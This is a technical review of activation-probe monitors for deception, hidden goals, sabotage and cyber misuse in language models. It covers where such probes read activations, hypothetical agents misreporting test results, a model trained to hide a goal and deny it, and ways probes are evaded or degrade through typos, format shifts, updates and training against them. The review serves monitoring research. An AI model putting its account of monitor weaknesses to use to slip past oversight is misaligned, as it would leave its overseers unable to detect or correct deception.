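The study is good evidence that information about a scene is spread over a reply, but weak evidence against punctuation as a place to probe. A "single position" here means the same place in every reply, such as the 57th token, which could be a comma in one reply and a noun in the next. Comparisons between replies would therefore partly reflect the difference between a comma and a noun. Averaging over 128 tokens removes much of this variation. The last position is also a poor test of whether punctuation holds summaries, because the researchers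 stopped each reply after 128 tokens, often in mid-sentence. A fairer test would probe the full stop at the end of a sentence in each reply.

The grid experiment also used generated text, and its probes worked well at single tokens. The two results are compatible because one property stays fixed during generation and the other can change. The scene in a caption is the same throughout, so averaging over tokens collects more evidence about it. The move that GPT-OSS-20B is most likely to make can change from one sentence to the next. Averaging over its whole chain of reasoning would mix discarded moves with the one it is about to make, so it makes more sense to probe a single recent token or the full stop of the latest sentence.

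## Where deception and intent monitors read activations

In the grid experiment, probes read GPT-OSS-20B's next move better at sentence-final punctuation than at random tokens. It would be convenient if the same were true of lies, because a program can find full stops without understanding the text. But the argument for a monitor that reads at punctuation needs four premises:

1. Models consolidate their judgments at punctuation.
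2. A probe can read those judgments more easily there than at other tokens.
3. This is true of deception and harmful intent, not only of sentiment and truth.
4. It is true of the model a developer has deployed, on the text that model processes in use.

Whether models consolidate judgments at punctuation depends on the model. Pythia-2.8b relies on commas for sentiment, but a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model barely relies on full stops to solve logic puzzles. A monitor that reads activations at punctuation could work even if the model doesn't consolidate judgments there, since it only has to detect them. But judgments do need to be easier to detect there than at other tokens, and the evidence for that is thin, because the best-chosen tokens in the grid did even better. Most of the evidence on deception, intent and deployed models comes from research on monitors.

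### When each property can first be known

"Deception" and "harmful intent" cover several properties, which a monitor could detect at different tokens. Suppose an AI agent tests a program and the log in its context shows three failures. The user asks "Did the tests pass?" and the agent replies "All tests passed."

| Property | Where it could first be known |
|---|---|
| The user's request is harmful | At the word that makes it harmful, which may come in a later message |
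| The model intends to deceive | Before the first word of the reply |
| The statement is false | At the full stop that completes it |
| The model's help is harmful | Where its reasoning, reply or tool call starts to provide that help |

After "passed", the agent could still add "except three", so the full stop is a natural place to check whether the statement is false. If the agent has a reason to hide the failures, it could decide to lie earlier, at the marker before its reply or in its reasoning before that. A monitor that reads only at the full stop would miss the chance to detect that intention before the agent states the lie.

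A false statement and an intention to deceive can also occur separately. An agent that misread the log would say "All tests passed" in good faith. One that answered "All the new tests passed", knowing that three old ones had failed, would mislead the user with a true statement.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intention in *Telling FIBS*. They probe for knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. Such a statement can be true if the model is mistaken. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes don't test for knowing falsehoods.

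Harmful intent may become clear only late in a request. "Delete the server logs" sounds like routine maintenance until the user adds "before the auditors see them". Detecting a harmful request also doesn't show whether the model will help with it.

### Averaging over a deceptive reply

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research published an influential set of deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B. Their method scores every token of the reply and averages the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* applies the same approach to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compares averaging with other pooling rules.

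Each pair of training examples has the same reply under two system prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be deceptive. The reply is the start of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers cut the last five words so that the model could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely. Because the reply is identical, any difference in its activations must come from the system prompt.

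The cut also removes the full stop, so a last-token probe is trained on a word in the middle of a sentence, such as "as", but tested at the end of a complete reply. The grid experiment showed that probes can lose accuracy when applied to a different kind of token from the one they were trained on. Poor last-token results here are therefore weak evidence against the idea that models consolidate judgments at punctuation.

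The researchers tested the probes on text that differed from the probes' training data. The table gives AUROC for detecting deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief.

| Property | Last token, logistic regression | Mean, logistic regression | Learned attention | Last token, difference of means | Mean, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
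| Deception | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.679 |
| High stakes | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.879 | 0.802 |

For deception, averaging activations across tokens works much better than using the last token when the probe is fit with logistic regression, but slightly worse when it is fit with a difference of means. The best token position can therefore depend on how researchers fit the probe. None of these probes would make a good monitor, because even the best one catches only 7.5% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using the larger model, scored 0.964 on a set of role-playing scenarios where the best probe here scored 0.706.

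One of the two deception test sets, AI Liar, comes close to testing whether a probe can detect deception at a full stop. In one scenario, a salesperson tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The reply is the same in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the system prompt determines whether it is true. The last token in this example is the closing full stop. A difference-of-means probe at the last token had an AUROC of 0.959 on the whole set.

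Activations at a full stop can therefore differ between an honest and a deceptive use of the same sentence. But the set has only 54 examples, and averaging activations over the reply gave a higher score, 0.992. The deceptive version of the T-shirt scenario also promises the model a high reward for a sale, so the activations at the full stop may reflect this pressure to sell rather than the lie.

### What a sycophancy probe reads

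The last token did best on sycophancy. In a typical test, a self-described math professor says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model believes. A candid reply ends in 6, while a sycophantic one is "I think 18 − 12 = 5." The last token is the full stop, right after the only number that differs, so its activations could distinguish the two replies just by carrying a copy of that number.

To make the task harder, the researchers included cases where the user is right and the model agrees. These made up 29% of the candid replies in training. If the share is similar in the math test, a probe that detects only agreement would correctly rank the 71% of candid replies that disagree and tie on the rest:

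$$0.71 + \frac{0.29}{2} = 0.855$$

The five probes scored between 0.802 and 0.879, so they may have learned to detect little more than whether the model agreed. The researchers acknowledge they didn't check for this shortcut.

In one sycophantic reply from this experiment, the attention probe put 0.38 of its weight on the word that echoed the user's answer. The replies are about a dozen tokens long, so an equal share would be about 0.08. In this example, at least, the probe put more weight on a content word than on the punctuation. The full stop may still have held as much information. On new examples from the training topics, a logistic-regression probe at the last token scored 0.975, and the attention probe scored 0.974. When two tokens hold much the same information, training can put the weight on either.

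### Where learned attention does worse than a mean

Learned attention did slightly worse than the mean on deception and high stakes in the new test sets. On held-out examples that resembled the training data, it matched the mean on deception, at 1.000, and narrowly beat it on high stakes, with 0.996 against 0.993. The probe may have learned which tokens were informative in the training texts and then given too much weight to the wrong ones elsewhere. The mean avoids this problem because its weights aren't learned. Wang and colleagues' results on imagined scenes, where the mean also beat learned attention, fit this explanation.

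McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes with learned attention were slightly better at detecting high-stakes conversations, in which the model's response could lead to serious harm even if the user means well. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from synthetic conversations and tested them on six other collections, including medical dialogues and conversations in which an assistant uses tools.

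McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules. Learned attention, the mean and an average weighted by each token's score did best, with only small differences between them. Using the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

However, the last token can attend to the whole conversation, so the last-token probe should have done well if Llama-3.3-70B summarised the stakes there in a form that transferred to new texts. The probe's poor results are evidence against consolidation at the end of a conversation, but they provide little evidence about the full stops and newlines within it. The probe may also have done poorly because real conversations end differently from the synthetic ones.

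For high stakes, the deception and sycophancy comparison also excluded turn markers and other chat formatting, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. The stated reason was that this text is identical in every conversation and dilutes the average. This is sound for markers before the user's message, but excluding the markers after it may remove a useful place to read activations.

### Asking a question and reading the full stop after the answer

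Hollinsworth and colleagues used a full stop more deliberately than the other studies. They gave AI agents a task along with a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each action, they added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and wrote the model's answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes."

If the agent has been working on the hidden task, it knows that the added answer, "No.", is false. The probes can therefore check a short statement for dishonesty instead of judging the agent's conduct directly, and the statement's full stop is at a known position. Two of the four probes read only that full stop, while the other two read all the tokens of the added question and answer.

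The monitor scores both answers and subtracts one from the other:

$$\text{suspicion} = s(\text{No.}) - s(\text{Yes.})$$

Suppose an honest agent is deleting files at the user's request. Deletion looks alarming, so the probe might give 0.8 after "No." and 0.7 after "Yes.", a difference of 0.1. For a saboteur, the scores might be 0.9 and 0.3, a difference of 0.6. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything that makes a transcript look suspicious under either answer.

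The researchers trained the probes on 152,980 transcripts, most of which contain similar added questions. In SHADE-Arena, a test of agents with hidden tasks, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions. In most of the larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other, so reading one full stop worked nearly as well as reading the whole question and answer.

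Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, was the exception. On it, the linear probe at the full stop scored 0.89, a more flexible probe at the same token scored 0.94, and the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98. The gap was wider in a second environment, BashArena, where the single-token probes scored between 0.73 and 0.85 and the many-token probes scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

Reading more tokens is only one possible reason for the gap between the multi-token and single-token probes. The multi-token probes also combine six layers before scoring, while the single-token probes score each layer separately and average the results. In addition, the flexible single-token probe used settings that suited Kimi K3 poorly. Parameter count doesn't explain the gap, because one multi-token probe has only half as many parameters as the flexible single-token probe.

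This is the best evidence that a full stop can be useful for detecting deception, but it doesn't show that the full stop is a better place to read than the tokens around it. The researchers could test this by training the same linear probe at "No", at the full stop and at the end-of-turn marker. There appears to be no such published experiment for deception. A full stop that researchers add after a one-word answer may also hold different information from the full stops in an agent's own reports.

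### Hidden goals and intentions

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript. They trained a model to steer some users towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model had this goal only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, a probe distinguished false denials of this goal from true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997.

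For free-tier customers, the probe's AUROC was 0.75, and it flagged only 2% of denials at a threshold that caught 94% for enterprise customers. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-tier role doesn't believe it has the goal. A monitor that detects knowing falsehoods can therefore miss a goal that is inactive in the current conversation, no matter where it reads activations.

In another experiment, the researchers tested eight models with hidden goals, including this one. Comparing the probabilities a model assigned to admitting and denying that it had lied gave a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of a multi-token probe, so reading activations is not always better than asking the model. For sabotage by large models, though, the best probes beat this simpler method.

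An earlier result from Anthropic is closer to detecting an intention. In 2024, its researchers built probes from pairs of answers to general questions, such as "yes" and "no" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" These probes predicted when models with a planted trigger would switch to harmful behaviour, with AUROC scores above 0.99. The researchers had trained this behaviour into the models, which may have made it easier to detect than an intention that arises on its own.

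### Harmful requests in long prompts

Misuse monitors often have to find a short harmful passage in a very long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the reply.

Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones. If a probe averages over all tokens, a 20-token harmful instruction in a 20,000-token prompt makes up 0.1% of the average. Learned attention can in principle concentrate on the instruction, but Kramár and colleagues found that it caused too many false alarms on long inputs.

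They tried two replacements. The first, MultiMax, takes the highest token score from each of several scoring functions and adds them. The second calculates a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. Such a window can fall entirely inside the harmful instruction, so the other 19,980 tokens don't dilute it. Both designs locate the harmful passage whether or not it ends at a delimiter.

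The researchers found that training on long prompts instead gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Even with the new designs, attackers who adapt to the monitor can still get past it.

OpenAI, like Google, uses such probes. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of internal monitoring, before reviews by other models and by people. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compare their own monitor with several earlier designs. They describe an Anthropic design that smooths the scores of successive tokens and an OpenAI design with learned attention that decays over time. None of the designs they compare gives punctuation a special role.

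### Scoring every token of a session

Alfano and colleagues built their monitor for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The monitor reads the activation at every token and updates a small running memory, so each score reflects the current token and the tokens before it. It raises an alert at the first token whose score crosses a threshold.

Punctuation affects only how the training data is labelled. Before the monitor is trained, a language model divides each session into chunks that each contain one request, action or explanation, choosing from possible boundaries between sentences, paragraphs and blocks of code. It labels each chunk as harmful or harmless, or leaves it unlabelled if the answer is unclear. The monitor learns from these labels but can raise an alert anywhere in a chunk.

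The monitor detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data, with thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Kimi K3 detected 72.7% when it read the text instead. The researchers also compared probe designs using a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe | Chunks in long agent sessions | Single requests |
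|---|---|---|
| Running memory | 0.884 | 0.867 |
| Current token only | 0.835 | 0.866 |
| Learned attention over all tokens so far | 0.786 | 0.873 |

Learned attention did worst on long sessions but slightly better than the others on single requests. A likely reason is that attention over the whole session keeps giving weight to an earlier harmful request after the model has refused it or moved on. A single request has no earlier text to cause this problem.

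The difference between the first two rows is relevant to whether models store summaries at delimiters. Each chunk's score is the highest score of any token in it, so the current-token probe could have used a full stop or newline that held a complete summary. The probe with a running memory still did better, so some of the relevant information was apparently not easy to read at any single token. However, the current-token probe had to handle every kind of token, and a probe trained only on delimiters might have done better on them.

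Training labels matter at least as much as the choice of probe. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one label for the whole session. In one comparison, the score for locating harmful requests fell from 0.900 with chunk labels to 0.641 with session labels, while the score for identifying harmful sessions rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A probe can therefore be good at recognising a harmful session but poor at locating the harm within it.

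In 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the first alert came within the first harmful chunk. It came earlier in 279 sessions and later in 795, and 168 sessions had no alert. Some of the early alerts may be correct, since the researchers found that many flagged chunks labeled harmless in these sessions appeared to contain harmful content.

The monitor was better at detecting harmful requests than harmful help. At a stricter setting, designed to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 71.4% of harmful requests and 62.3% of harmful help. A developer who wants to stop the model from helping can't rely on the 71.4% figure.

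### The cost of taking a maximum

A monitor that flags a session whenever any sentence crosses a threshold is taking a maximum, and its false alarms accumulate. Suppose each harmless sentence has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. Over 1,000 sentences, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A monitor with a false alarm rate that looks very low for one sentence would therefore flag 63% of harmless sessions of this length. To reduce this to 1% of sessions, the developer would need a rate of about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sentences. That requires a stricter threshold, which will cause the monitor to miss more harmful sentences.

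False alarms cluster in certain sessions, so fewer sessions have one than the formula, which assumes independence, predicts. At the looser of its two settings, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.80% of chunks in wholly harmless sessions and 5.44% of the sessions themselves. Given the number of chunks in the test data, these rates imply an average of about two flagged chunks per flagged session.

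Reading only at full stops gives a monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm. If sentences average 25 tokens, it makes 1,000 checks for every 25,000 made by a monitor that reads every token. But false alarms fall by much less than 25-fold, because neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores. Developers can also account for the number of checks by setting the threshold using the highest score in each session, as Alfano and colleagues did.

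Their monitor shows that reading every token can be practical. With the same thresholds, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some more than a million tokens long. Learned attention flagged 1.62%. The risk of false alarms is therefore a reason to set thresholds on whole sessions, but only a weak reason to restrict a monitor to punctuation.

### From test data to a deployed model

A probe that works in an experiment may not work on the text a deployed model processes. At their stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues detected 92.1% of harmful sessions in synthetic data but only 72.7% in deployment data, and the share of harmless sessions they flagged rose from 0.2% to 1.3%. They had trained the monitor on both kinds of data, so a monitor can perform worse on deployment data even when its training included some.

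A change in formatting can make a probe fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Nemotron-3 Nano, a small model, with its earlier reasoning either removed from the transcript or left in. The actions and labels were the same, but leaving in the reasoning lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60, which made some of them no better than chance. In the largest Nemotron-3 model, the same change shifted AUROC by less than 0.02.

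Other results are more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes almost entirely on text from models other than the ones they monitored, yet the probes detected sabotage in actions that the monitored agents chose themselves. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the target setting improved their probes for detecting high-stakes conversations. But without such examples, their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor.

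The deployed model also changes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, developed a probe that describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples. It kept more of its accuracy after model updates than ordinary probes did. A probe from one model could also be used on another, though AUROC on a set of safety prompts fell from 0.949 to 0.864.

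This test used activations averaged over all the tokens of a reply, so the results don't show whether probes at punctuation would survive an update better or worse. There is some reason to expect them to do worse, because even closely related models can use a delimiter differently. Gemma-3-27B relies on the newline to choose a rhyme, but Gemma-3-12B doesn't. After an update, a developer would need to check on the new model's own traffic whether full stops are still a good place to read.

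## How a monitor that reads at punctuation can fail or be evaded

A monitor that reads only at full stops has nothing to read in a text without them. Many chat messages and most headings, list items and lines of code end without one. AI agents do much of their work through tool calls, so an agent could delete a customer's records with a command whose only full stop is in the file name "ledger.db". A probe there would read an activation from the middle of a name. A monitor that looks only for the English full stop would also miss sentence endings in Chinese, which has its own full stop, and in Thai, which usually puts a space between sentences.

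### Merged tokens and missing boundaries

A program that searches for the plain full-stop token can also miss full stops, because some tokenizers merge a full stop and the newlines after it into one token. In the rhyme experiments, the Llama and Qwen tokenizers merged a comma and a newline in this way. A merged token has its own embedding, so a probe trained on plain full stops may work poorly on it, just as the punctuation probes in the grid experiment worked poorly on other tokens.

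Developers can avoid missing punctuation marks that are merged with other characters in a token by finding the ends of sentences in the text and then looking up the matching tokens. The probe still needs training examples of each kind of token, and this method doesn't help when there is no mark at all.

*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of how delimiters affect probes that detect whether two words rhyme. Across four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did about equally well with a slash, a comma or a dot between the words, and consistently worse with no delimiter. But removing the delimiter may also have changed how the tokenizer split the words, and the result may not carry over to harmful requests, which are very different from word pairs.

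### How models react to a different delimiter

On some tasks, the choice of delimiter greatly affects a model's performance. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between worked examples in a prompt. The gap between the best and worst character on MMLU was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no more robust than the 8-billion-parameter one.

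GPT-4o's gap was 45.6 points, but this exaggerates its sensitivity because most characters made far less difference. Its worst score, 33.0% with a question mark, was more than four standard deviations below its average of 69.3%. All these models are well behind today's best. The researchers measured answers, not probe scores, but a delimiter that changes the answer this much must also change activations somewhere in the model.

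David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect malicious messages from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the marker that ends the user's turn. They then added about three ordinary typing slips near the end of each test message, such as a typo in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

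AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed most of the damage. Adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance. A more flexible probe at the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, which suggests the problem was where the probe read rather than how it classified.

The reason seems to be that a slip has a strong but local effect. In the three models the researchers examined, a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average. In Llama, the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about 10 tokens. A marker right after the message is well inside that range. Changing the final question mark to a full stop rotated the marker's activation by 7.9°, almost a quarter of the average angle between two different prompts (34.6°).

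The slips also included misspelled words and misplaced capitals, so the 12-point loss is not the effect of punctuation alone. It still shows that a delimiter can be an unreliable place to read even when it is always present. A full stop after a misspelled word would probably be unreliable too.

### When a probe learns the format

A probe can also learn to detect a text's format instead of the intended property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a prompt comes from a test or ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, a probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. After the probe was trained on data in which format no longer predicted the label, the error rate fell to 7.2%.

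Other probes perform about as well on new formats. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on questions in one format and tested it on the same facts in four others, one with corrupted characters. The probe's AUROC changed by 0.034 on average and by 0.063 at most, and rose slightly in some models.

The two results are compatible because tests and ordinary prompts looked different in the first study, while every training question in the second had the same format, so format couldn't help the probe predict the label. A monitor that reads at punctuation could also rely on format if its harmless examples come from edited prose and its harmful ones from hastily typed chats, because the final punctuation mark would then predict the label.

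Developers should test a monitor on the same examples in several formats, including lists, code and text without final punctuation, and check the false alarm rate as well as AUROC. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a further check, training the same kind of probe to predict which dataset each example came from. If the new probe does about as well as the original, the original may be detecting the source dataset.

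### What a clean reading rules out

Even when the punctuation mark is present and the format is familiar, a model can keep the relevant information at other tokens. With Pythia-2.8b's attention frozen, its commas supplied only about half of the patching effect in the party stories. A low score at a full stop shows only that this probe found nothing at this token, so the model may still have represented the harm.

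In the typing experiment, for example, three probes that read every token each lost at most 0.5 points on the same altered messages. The evidence of malicious intent was still readable in the model's activations, but the probe at the marker missed more of it.

This changes how much a clean reading is worth. With a false alarm rate of 1%, 99% of harmless messages get a clean reading. Before the slips, 2.6% of malicious messages did too, and afterwards 14.6% did. A clean reading therefore divides the odds that a message is malicious by

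$$\frac{0.99}{0.026} \approx 38 \quad \text{before the slips, and by} \quad \frac{0.99}{0.146} \approx 7 \quad \text{afterwards.}$$

### Hybrid models and gated attention

Developers are also changing the attention mechanism, which could change where a model stores its summaries. Many recent models are hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and the rest, spaced between them, use ordinary (full) attention. A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one.

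*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) reports that in 12 public hybrid models, with up to 397 billion parameters, massive activations rise sharply just before each full attention layer and fall again after it. In an ordinary transformer, they persist through the middle layers.

In one of their 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid designs, the values between spikes averaged 18% of the spikes' height with one full attention layer in every 12, and 78% with one in every three. In the sentence pair "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spikes were mainly at the first word and the first full stop, the same two tokens that acted as sinks in OLMo. The hybrid design therefore changed which layers had spikes more than it changed which tokens had them.

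The choice of layer may matter more in a hybrid model for a probe at that first full stop. A massive activation leaves very little of a token's other content, so the probe would recover the least at the full attention layers and could recover more at the linear layers between spikes.

Gated attention affects sinks more directly. After a head combines the values from earlier tokens, a gate multiplies the result by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. When the head's output isn't useful, the gate can reduce it to near zero, so the head no longer needs a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that gates reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In the hybrid models, gates on the full attention layers made the spikes much smaller but didn't remove them.

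*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, September 2026) reports an inconclusive test of gates in models with about one million parameters. Gates lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share had ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs without gates. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model, so the test provides little evidence about gates that have learned to close.

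Both gating studies measured attention sinks at the first token, not at delimiters. If gates make sinks unnecessary, full stops that used to act as sinks might be able to hold summaries instead. None of the three studies tested whether summaries move when the sinks change.

There is some reason to expect that linear attention layers could cause a monitor that reads at punctuation to miss information. A linear attention layer can carry information forward in its running memory, so the model has less need to store it at a particular token. A probe on the residual stream reads only what the layer writes from that memory at each token, not the memory itself.

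Kimi K3 combines both changes. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers are linear and the other 24 have gates. On this model, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes at a single full stop did worse than probes that read many tokens. The architecture is another possible reason for that gap.

### Reading more tokens and more layers

Pooling over all tokens avoids much of the problem with relying on punctuation, because the monitor doesn't need a full stop to be present and can use the information wherever the model stores it. The monitors from Google and Reflection AI already read every token. The table shows how well pooling protected the probes of David and colleagues against typing errors.

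| Tokens the probe reads | Change with slips near the end | Change with typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-turn marker | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Last 16, averaged | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All, averaged after a small network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All, learned attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All, MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The changes are percentage-point differences in the share of malicious messages caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Averaging over all tokens was the best defence against slips near the end but the worst against typos throughout, because those errors affect too much of the average. Learned attention and MultiMax can give more weight to less damaged tokens, and they held up reasonably well in both cases. These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the heavy typos were a stress test, not typical of what users write.

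Pooling helps much less with unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers tested each probe on datasets it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 77.5% at the marker and 82.1% with MultiMax. On the held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the marker probe caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false alarm rate. This loss is far larger than the loss from typing slips, so broad training data probably matters more than the choice of token.

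A developer who wants to keep a single-token probe can give it a more stable token to read. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the text before the model replied. A probe they trained at this position caught 99.3% of malicious messages without slips and 98.7% of those with them. Training the original probe on messages with slips raised its score on such messages to only 93.8%. Processing the added text took an extra 71 to 135 milliseconds with 32 requests at a time. The added text also gives the probe a place to read when the user leaves out the final punctuation.

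There is less evidence for reading several layers. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, chose the best layer for detecting harmful requests eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23. The layer that works best on one dataset may therefore not be best on another, and a one-layer probe can miss information spread across layers.

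Reading every token slows the model, but the slowdown can be small. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues found that their monitor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on a fifth GPU, and by 4.8% when it shared one of the four GPUs that served the model. Sharing a GPU also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### Checking again after each update

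An update can make a probe less accurate even if the architecture stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes at the last token of the prompt in two models and kept them fixed while the models changed. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, did so in 1% to 3%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but had shifted.

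Tsatsos found much less damage. Switching from the base model to a chat or reasoning model built from it changed the AUROC of probes for harmful requests by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main dataset. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Duan tested four properties at six fixed layers, and the worst results were for private information. Tsatsos tested only harmful requests, at the best layer, and averaged over the last eight tokens.

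A monitor's false alarm rate can change even when its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

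The developer can repair this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which requires no new labels. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the false alarm rate back to its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore any detection the probe has lost, so the developer also needs labelled harmful examples to check how many the monitor still catches.

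### Adding a monitor that reads the text

A monitor that reads the text doesn't depend on where the model stores information, so it isn't affected if an update to the model moves that information to another token. Each kind of monitor also did better on some tests. Alfano and colleagues' probe detected more of the harmful chunks in long agent sessions than Kimi K3 did by reading the text. Its advantage was smaller on single requests, where it caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3. On harmless coding sessions, the text monitors had false-positive rates of at most 0.09%, compared with 0.56% for the probe, though the text monitors judged each session as a whole.

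How many harmful messages a probe and a text monitor catch together depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose each catches 80% and their misses are independent. If either can raise an alert, together they catch 96%. If the text monitor checks only what the probe has flagged, they catch 64%. The second arrangement saves computation and removes false alarms, but it can't catch anything the probe missed. To catch some of those messages, the text monitor also has to read at least a sample of what the probe passed, and running a second language model adds cost and delay.

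### Keeping the monitor out of training

Activation signals can degrade when someone optimizes a model or an input against the monitor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that this can happen even in well-intentioned training. In models trained to lower a fixed probe's score, activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained.

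The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. The models gave fewer harmful answers, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness in their activations. The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure. Training against probes is therefore not always self-defeating, at least in the models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

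There is still a strong case for keeping the deployed monitor out of training, because once a developer has trained a model to lower a probe's score, a low score from that probe is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe. A developer who trains against probes should keep a separate monitor, with its own test data, that is not used in training.
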